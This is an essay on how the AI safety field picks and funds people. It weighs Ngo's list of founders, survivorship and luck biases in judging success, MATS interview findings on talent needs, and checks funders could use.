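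In February 2022 Christiano publicly recorded a disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky came closer, but both had thought it unlikely. If we take 8% and 16% as their forecasts, Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on similar questions. Five independent questions that each favoured him by two to one would raise the odds to 32 to one.

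## What a list of founders can teach about choosing people

Someone who decides that the people who worried early about AI were right will want to find more people like them. In a LessWrong comment, Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, tried to identify those early figures by dividing the history of AI safety into four waves and naming some of the people in each.

Ngo's "founders" established the field's early institutions and ideas before about 2015. He named eleven, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Scott Alexander, Holden Karnofsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Shane Legg. The other four are Anna Salamon, who helped start a centre that teaches reasoning skills; the researcher Carl Shulman; the computer engineer Wei Dai; and Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage Research. An "old guard" that included Paul Christiano joined or supported them in the same years.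 The "safety scalers", among whom Ngo counts himself, arrived between about 2015 and 2020, and the "newcomers" came later. He admitted that all of this rested on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources".

The warning was fair. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, meet Ngo's definition but aren't on his list. Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute for a time and started its conference, and Jaan Tallinn, who paid for much of the early work, are also missing. Most of the eleven people on the list became known for their writing or ideas.

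These gaps matter more than they would in a list meant only to thank people, because Ngo used his to ask whether anyone in the two later waves could have founded AI safety, and if not, where such people are now. The answer would affect talent strategy, meaning decisions about whom to seek, train, hire and fund, and for which roles.

### Why later entrants might look less impressive

Ngo granted that founding a field takes somewhat different skills from extending one. Still, he kept having his most insightful conversations with people who had been in the field from the start. He thought Vassar was doing the best thinking about the field's failures, and that Yudkowsky was still the most able to make the public take the problem seriously.

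He offered four explanations. Blogging was new when the founders started, and it brought people and ideas together in a way that is hard to repeat. The founders may also seem brilliant because everyone else works within the framework they built, until its problems pile up and someone builds a new one. The effective altruism movement may have changed the kind of person the field attracts. The world may also now produce fewer people who can start movements. He added that he might just be too pessimistic.

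The founders and the newcomers may also be the same kind of people. Ngo's founders are those he still thinks about ten to 25 years later, while his newcomers include everyone who turned up recently, and he says he knows them less well. A fairer comparison would compare today's newcomers with everyone around the Singularity Institute in 2004, including volunteers nobody remembers. The founders have also had much longer to practise and become famous. Ngo notes that many people could in principle have written a less gloomy version of Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

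Wei Dai, who is on the list, wondered why the field hadn't started earlier. Vernor Vinge had set out much of the argument in 1993, but nobody founded the field until around 2000. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Bostrom worried about AI very early, but he was a doctoral student and couldn't start his institute until 2005. Dai found it stranger that nobody with an established reputation had started the field before them. Even Vinge, a professor of computer science, stayed off the early mailing lists, as far as Dai knew.

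Dai's own story suggests a partial answer. In 1994, as a first-year student, he read one of Vinge's novels and began to worry about a future AI takeover. But he expected plenty of smarter people to work on the problem, so he went into applied cryptography instead. He was recalling this three decades later, but if his memory is accurate, someone whom Ngo counts as a founder at first left the problem to others. Other people may have made the same choice and never returned to the problem.

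Ngo wasn't surprised that the founders were young. He thought young people and outsiders usually start new fields because they have less to lose and existing ideas have shaped them less. Dai replied that the fields he could think of, such as cryptography and game theory, had much more established founders, though those fields were also narrower and more mathematical. He then posted an AI system's summary of the founders, who were a mix of established and young people. John von Neumann was already an eminent mathematician when he helped found game theory, but Alan Turing was young when he helped found the theory of computation, and Ralph Merkle was a student when he helped found modern cryptography.

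Both men were arguing from fields that exist. To find out whether young outsiders are better than professors at founding fields, they would also need to count the fields each group tried and failed to found.

Dai also said that starting a new approach within an existing field may take different abilities from starting the field. This point matters more for hiring, because AI safety already exists and even a perfect description of its founders might be a poor guide to whom it needs now.

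### From a list to a strategy

Suppose a funder notices that most of the famous figures in AI safety wrote blogs, and decides to favour bloggers. Imagine that 10,000 people have entered the field, and that 2,000 of them wrote blogs. Historians remember 20 entrants as influential, 12 bloggers and 8 others. A thorough search of the records then finds that 50 people, including those 20, were in fact influential:

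| | Entrants | Remembered as influential | In fact influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 15 (0.75%) |
| Others | 8,000 | 8 (0.1%) | 35 (0.44%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 (0.2%) | 50 (0.5%) |

A funder who relied on the historians would think bloggers were six times as likely as other people to become influential, when they were actually about 1.7 times as likely. The historians remembered 80% of the influential bloggers but only 23% of the other influential people. Influential bloggers were therefore 3.5 times as likely to be remembered, and multiplying 1.7 by 3.5 gives the funder's estimate of six.

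If the funder has 2,000 places and gives them all to bloggers, she gets 15 influential people. A lottery would give her about ten. Favouring bloggers therefore helps, but much less than she expected from the remembered figures, which suggested 12 people instead of four. She also turns away 35 of the 50 influential people.

Even the corrected difference may be due to chance. With so few influential people, a standard 95% interval for the factor of 1.7 runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, which includes 1, or no difference. If the difference is real, the cause could still be something bloggers tend to have, such as free time or well-connected friends, rather than blogging itself.

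Correcting for who gets remembered can raise our estimate of a trait's value as well as lower it. Discreet people are easy to forget, so a list of famous names probably makes discretion look less valuable than it is.

### When the greatest success is weak evidence of ability

Even a complete list of influential people might not show who was most able. Denrell and Liu (2012) argued in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that people with extreme success can be less able, on average, than people who did merely very well.

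*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) illustrates the idea with a simulation of 50 firms. Each firm was equally likely to have high skill, worth one point, or low skill, worth nothing. Its performance was its skill plus its luck, which was set at random when the firm started and never changed. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth.

The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck followed a bell curve. But when luck had a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is more common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards its starting point of half.

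The chance that a firm is skilled, given its score, shows why. For the long-tailed distribution they used, a firm with score *s* is skilled with probability (1 + *s*²)/[(1 + *s*²) + (1 + (*s* − 1)²)]. This gives:

| Score | Chance of high skill, bell-curve luck | Chance of high skill, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | Practically certain | 50.5% |

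To score 100, a skilled firm needs 99 points of luck and an unskilled one needs 100. If the distribution of luck has a long tail, these are almost equally rare, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of skill. A firm that scored 2 is much more likely to be skilled.

The result depends on luck lasting from one period to the next. When Denrell and colleagues gave the firms new luck in every period, selection worked even with the long tail. A founder's luck probably lasts to some extent, because an early donor or a popular essay can keep bringing in money and colleagues for decades. Success in several unrelated ventures would be better evidence of ability than one huge success, but a famous founder's second venture benefits from the fame of the first.

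The result also depends on skill varying much less than luck, as it did among these firms, which differed by only one point of skill. If a few people are a hundred times as able as the rest, a score of 100 may be strong evidence that somebody is one of them.

In *The winner shouldn't take it all*, Liu draws the stronger lesson that we should not reward or imitate the winners. He thinks hard work and preparation explain moderate success well, but that being in the right place at the right time can outweigh merit at the very top. The simulation doesn't fully support his conclusion, because even the firms with the highest scores, though less impressive than they looked, were slightly more likely than a new firm to be skilled.

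### How admiration can distort hiring

Employers who admire the founders may look for people like them. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study based on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, describes something similar. Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test candidates' values actually tested their familiarity with the community, such as whether they had attended its events or learned its vocabulary. One person who matched candidates with jobs had been asked to look for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, although nobody had defined these qualities.

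Someone with more than 20 years in public health commented that several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were too rigid. She replied that public health workers constantly have to make decisions about new problems without enough information. An employer looking for a brilliant young outsider could easily miss her. But none of this shows that admiration for the founders caused these habits, and it's reasonable to want colleagues who share an organisation's aims.

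Admiration for winners also encourages gambling. Denrell and Fang note that managers and entrepreneurs who back a big hit get promoted, become rich and may appear on magazine covers. In a game where each player rolls either one twenty-sided die or five four-sided dice and the highest total wins, the five dice are the better choice against one opponent, because they average 12.5 and the single die averages 10.5. But among hundreds of players, somebody will probably score 20. The single die does this one time in 20, and the five dice only one time in 1,024. Anyone who wants to win therefore has to choose the single die, which lowers the average score.

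The bold attempts discussed earlier looked better than they were because the failures had disappeared from view. In the dice game, boldness does help the player, but only because a respectable score earns no reward. A funder who notices only the next famous founder gives applicants the same reason to gamble, although other people may bear the losses. Some people in the field think that few AI safety organisations could do much harm, but that a new frontier AI company could.

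Stories about geniuses may also put off people who could help. Dai left the work to people he imagined would be better at it, and an accountant who reads that eleven thinkers created AI safety might conclude that she couldn't be useful to it. Those who do apply can face other obstacles, such as the eight stages over eight months that one experienced professional went through for a job managing a small team. But encouraging everyone would have drawbacks too, since one organisation had already received 670 applications for a single post.

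### The people organisations say they need

Better evidence about roles comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other experts about whom the field needed, and sorted people into three types. John Teichman conducted 23 more interviews for MATS in late 2025.

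| Type | Work | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Develop original ideas that link theory with experiments | Few organisations wanted more | Most technical organisations interviewed expected their value to rise within two years |
| Iterators | Run many experiments quickly, usually on an existing research plan | First choice of AI companies' safety teams and of small organisations | Still strong, but AI may take over much of the work |
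| Amplifiers | Manage people and projects, and communicate | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance and policy |

Histories mostly celebrate Connectors. When MATS described the types in 2024, it gave Christiano as an example of a Connector and Chris Olah as an example of an Iterator. It named nobody in its description of Amplifiers, the people growing organisations most wanted to hire.

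A commenter on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* doubted that the large companies mainly wanted Iterators. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had said in April 2024 that management was its most important role. By late 2025, according to MATS, organisations also lacked senior researchers to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people, so organisations turned away promising candidates even when they had the money to pay them.

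Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, thinks status is part of the problem. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that researchers and prolific writers get more respect than people who build organisations and training programmes. He complains that a well-known podcast in the field rarely interviews founders unless they also do research. He declares a conflict of interest, since he is the kind of founder he wants people to respect, and admits that he has less evidence for his claims than he would like.

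One critic replied that the best organisations had founders who also wrote a lot and understood the problems deeply. If so, a history that celebrates writers may highlight something useful. Both sides named a few favourite organisations, which can't settle the question. They could check it by listing all the organisations started in a given year, along with what their founders had written beforehand, and comparing how the organisations turned out.

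The MATS interviews also have a survivorship problem, because they cover organisations that exist and leave out those that never started for lack of a founder. Many of the small organisations grew up around a single Connector's ideas, so it's no surprise that they didn't want another Connector. MATS said it had deliberately avoided saying much about who the field needed to start new organisations. Someone who thinks AI safety is heading in the wrong direction would not want a training programme to supply whatever kind of people the field's current employers ask for.

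### If a few people do most of the work

Ngo has given the best short statement of the opposing case. He used to think the early figures had been lucky, and that successful investors such as Peter Thiel just kept getting lucky. He has since decided that "you can actually be good not just lucky", so he has lost interest in recruiting a lot of people and hoping something good comes of it, and tries to reach only the very best.

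Plenty of evidence shows that a few people can account for much of a field's total output. Daniel and Todd reviewed studies of many kinds of work in *How much does performance differ between people?*. In the fields with the most unequal results, the top 1% accounted for 4% to more than 80% of the total, measured after the fact. For simpler jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the figure was 3 to 3.7%. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% accounted for more than two-thirds of the value.

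Such figures measure success, which can exaggerate differences in ability. Readers may all buy the best textbook and ignore one that is nearly as good. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013), in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, argued that the way other researchers measured job performance may have produced some of the extreme differences they found. Measures should, for example, cover the full range of performers and compare people in similar jobs.

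Combining several abilities doesn't necessarily produce such extremes either. If output were the product of two traits that each vary about as much as IQ scores, the top 1% would produce only about 1.6% of the total. Luck, fame or some much more unequal ability has to account for the rest of the top 1%'s share.

Still, an unequal result can matter enormously even if luck caused much of it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme with 100 places. Ten of them would each produce 50 units of good work if they got in, and the other 990 would produce 500 units between them. A programme that filled its places in one of these three ways could expect:

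| How it chooses | Exceptional people admitted | Expected work |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 100 |
| Test that picks out six of the ten | 6 | About 347 |
| Test that picks ordinary applicants twice as good as average but rejects all ten | 0 | About 101 |

A programme that refuses to look for exceptional people because its staff dislike the great-person account gives up more than two-thirds of what it could have achieved with the good test. But the third programme's staff also believe they are selective. They reject weak applicants and probably find the people they admit impressive, yet the programme does no better than a lottery, possibly because its interviewers distrust anyone unusual.

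The right policy therefore depends on how well selectors can recognise exceptional people beforehand. If they can, they should choose a few people carefully and support them generously. If they can't, they should give many people a cheap chance to try, then give more money to those who do well. Selectors who can recognise only clearly unsuitable people should reject them and avoid fine distinctions among the rest.

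### How much selectors can see in advance

In some fields, selectors have a fair amount of evidence about who will succeed. Daniel and Todd report that scientists' past citations help predict their later citations and awards, and that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad help predict success in mathematics. But after their review, they were slightly less confident that very large differences between people are widely predictable.

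A reader of their post mentioned a Canadian programme that rated inventions for a small fee. Many inventors who got bad ratings tried to start a company anyway, so researchers could check the ratings against what happened. Of the top-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, while none of the lowest-rated did. The ratings separated the best few percent from the rest but were poor at distinguishing among the inventions just below those. The researchers recorded only success or failure, so the result also doesn't show whether anybody could spot an enormous success among the merely good ones.

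Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 leading adults in sport, science, chess and music. They found that the best young performers and the best adult performers were mostly different people. About 82% of junior athletes who competed internationally never reached that level as adults, and 72% of adult internationals hadn't reached it as juniors.

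Out of 100 junior internationals, 18 would become adult internationals. Those 18 would make up 28% of about 64 adult internationals. Of the 146 people in at least one group, only 12% would be in both.

Early promise still counts for something, since 18 in 100 is far better than an ordinary young athlete's chance. Güllich and colleagues report that below the very top, better early performance generally predicts better later performance. The relationship reverses only among adults who have reached the highest levels, the best of whom tended to start more slowly. A slow starter who gets that far probably has other strengths. A funder should therefore take early success seriously but leave a way for people who succeed later to get funding.

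How well selectors can judge candidates in AI safety probably depends on the role. According to MATS, Iterators are relatively easy to recognise from their past work and from programming tests, while Connectors are "extremely difficult" to identify in advance. Most of the experts who had an opinion thought that identifying Connectors took extended conversations with several specialists, usually over weeks. This suggests testing applicants strictly for experimental work, but giving more people time to develop original ideas rather than trying to pick out the most promising from application forms.

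Work trials help, but employers disagree about how long they should last. Some told MATS that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people. Shorter trials may be better for finding good experimenters, and longer ones for finding people who can set their own direction. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that at one organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

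According to MATS, employers trust personal recommendations more than any other evidence. A colleague who has worked with a candidate knows more about them than an interviewer can learn in an hour. But recommendations favour people who already know someone the employer trusts. One commenter in the discussion of Ngo's views said that about a dozen people who were at one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. The commenter took this as a sign that they had influenced one another, rather than each working out the importance of AI alone.

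### Checks that funders and employers could use

The simplest improvement is to track entry cohorts. A training programme already has a list of each year's applicants, so it could ask their permission to follow up and find out what they are doing five years later. This might take one person a few weeks per cohort. The main difficulty is that people who left the field are less likely to answer, which reintroduces survivorship bias. Cohorts also miss anyone who, like Dai in 1994, never applied. Since very few people become highly influential, a single programme would have to measure something more common, such as who is still doing useful research.

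Before they know the results, selectors could also write down each applicant's chance of a specific outcome, such as leading a research project within five years. They would do this for the applicants they reject as well. At one minute each, 670 applicants would take about 11 hours. Comparing the estimates with the outcomes would show whether the selectors could tell good applicants from exceptional ones.

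Selectors may look wiser than they are, because a person who gets training and a salary is more likely to succeed than an equally able person who gets neither. Canada's inventors were unusual in that many went ahead despite a bad rating. A programme could partly solve this problem by filling some of its places by lottery from borderline applicants, though a few of those places would go to people its staff liked less.

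The people involved also have to agree in advance on what counts as success. Kidd said MATS participants had steadily improved, judging by their mentors' ratings, the jobs they got and their scores on programming tests. The programme's acceptance rate had also fallen, from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. A critic replied that participants had got worse, because many couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed. The low acceptance rate can't settle the matter, since it may only mean that more people are applying. The critic did propose the kind of record the field needs, a bet on how a group of new safety organisations would look in five years, judged by a panel of trusted outsiders.

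Predictions about whole roles need checking too. When a reader asked how well the 2024 MATS report had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally assessed it, though he thought it was broadly right. He suggested looking back in two years. It will be hard to score the report fairly then unless somebody decides beforehand what would count as a wrong prediction.

Contribution statements would make it easier to see what managers and engineers do. At the end of a project, the team would publish a short account of who had the idea, built the software, ran the experiments, managed the work and found the money. Writing it would often take only an hour or two, though settling a disagreement about credit could take much longer. Senior people may still dominate the wording, and the team may omit people it also left off the author list. A statement can't show who was hard to replace, which funders also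 need to know.

Records of failed projects would help funders who otherwise see only the successes. Researchers in this field rarely check one another's published work, let alone work that was never published. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that only one met his standard for complete reporting and none cited independent verification of its main claim. Navaie scored the papers alone in this pilot study, so the true rates could be quite different, but even the upper end of his estimate for independent verification was about 28%. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations properly.

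A funder could hold back the last 5% of each grant until the recipients send a page on what they tried, what went wrong and what it cost. Writing the page would take a day at most. People who hope for another grant will be tempted to describe a failure as a useful lesson, so the funder would have to show that honest reports won't hurt their chances. Some results may be too dangerous to publish, and people who never got a grant would have no reason to report anything.

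Historians and funders should also interview less visible people, such as operations staff, engineers, data labellers and former employees. Ten one-hour interviews would take perhaps two weeks, including preparation and writing up. These people may know that a celebrated plan worked only because someone quietly fixed it, or that a little-known manager kept a team together. They may exaggerate too, so interviewers should check their accounts against records from the time.

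It may be hard to get people to talk frankly. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they held back criticism of an organisation because it also acted as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. Promising anonymity helps less than it would in a larger field, because a phrase like "a former operations manager at a small institute in Berkeley" may describe only one person.
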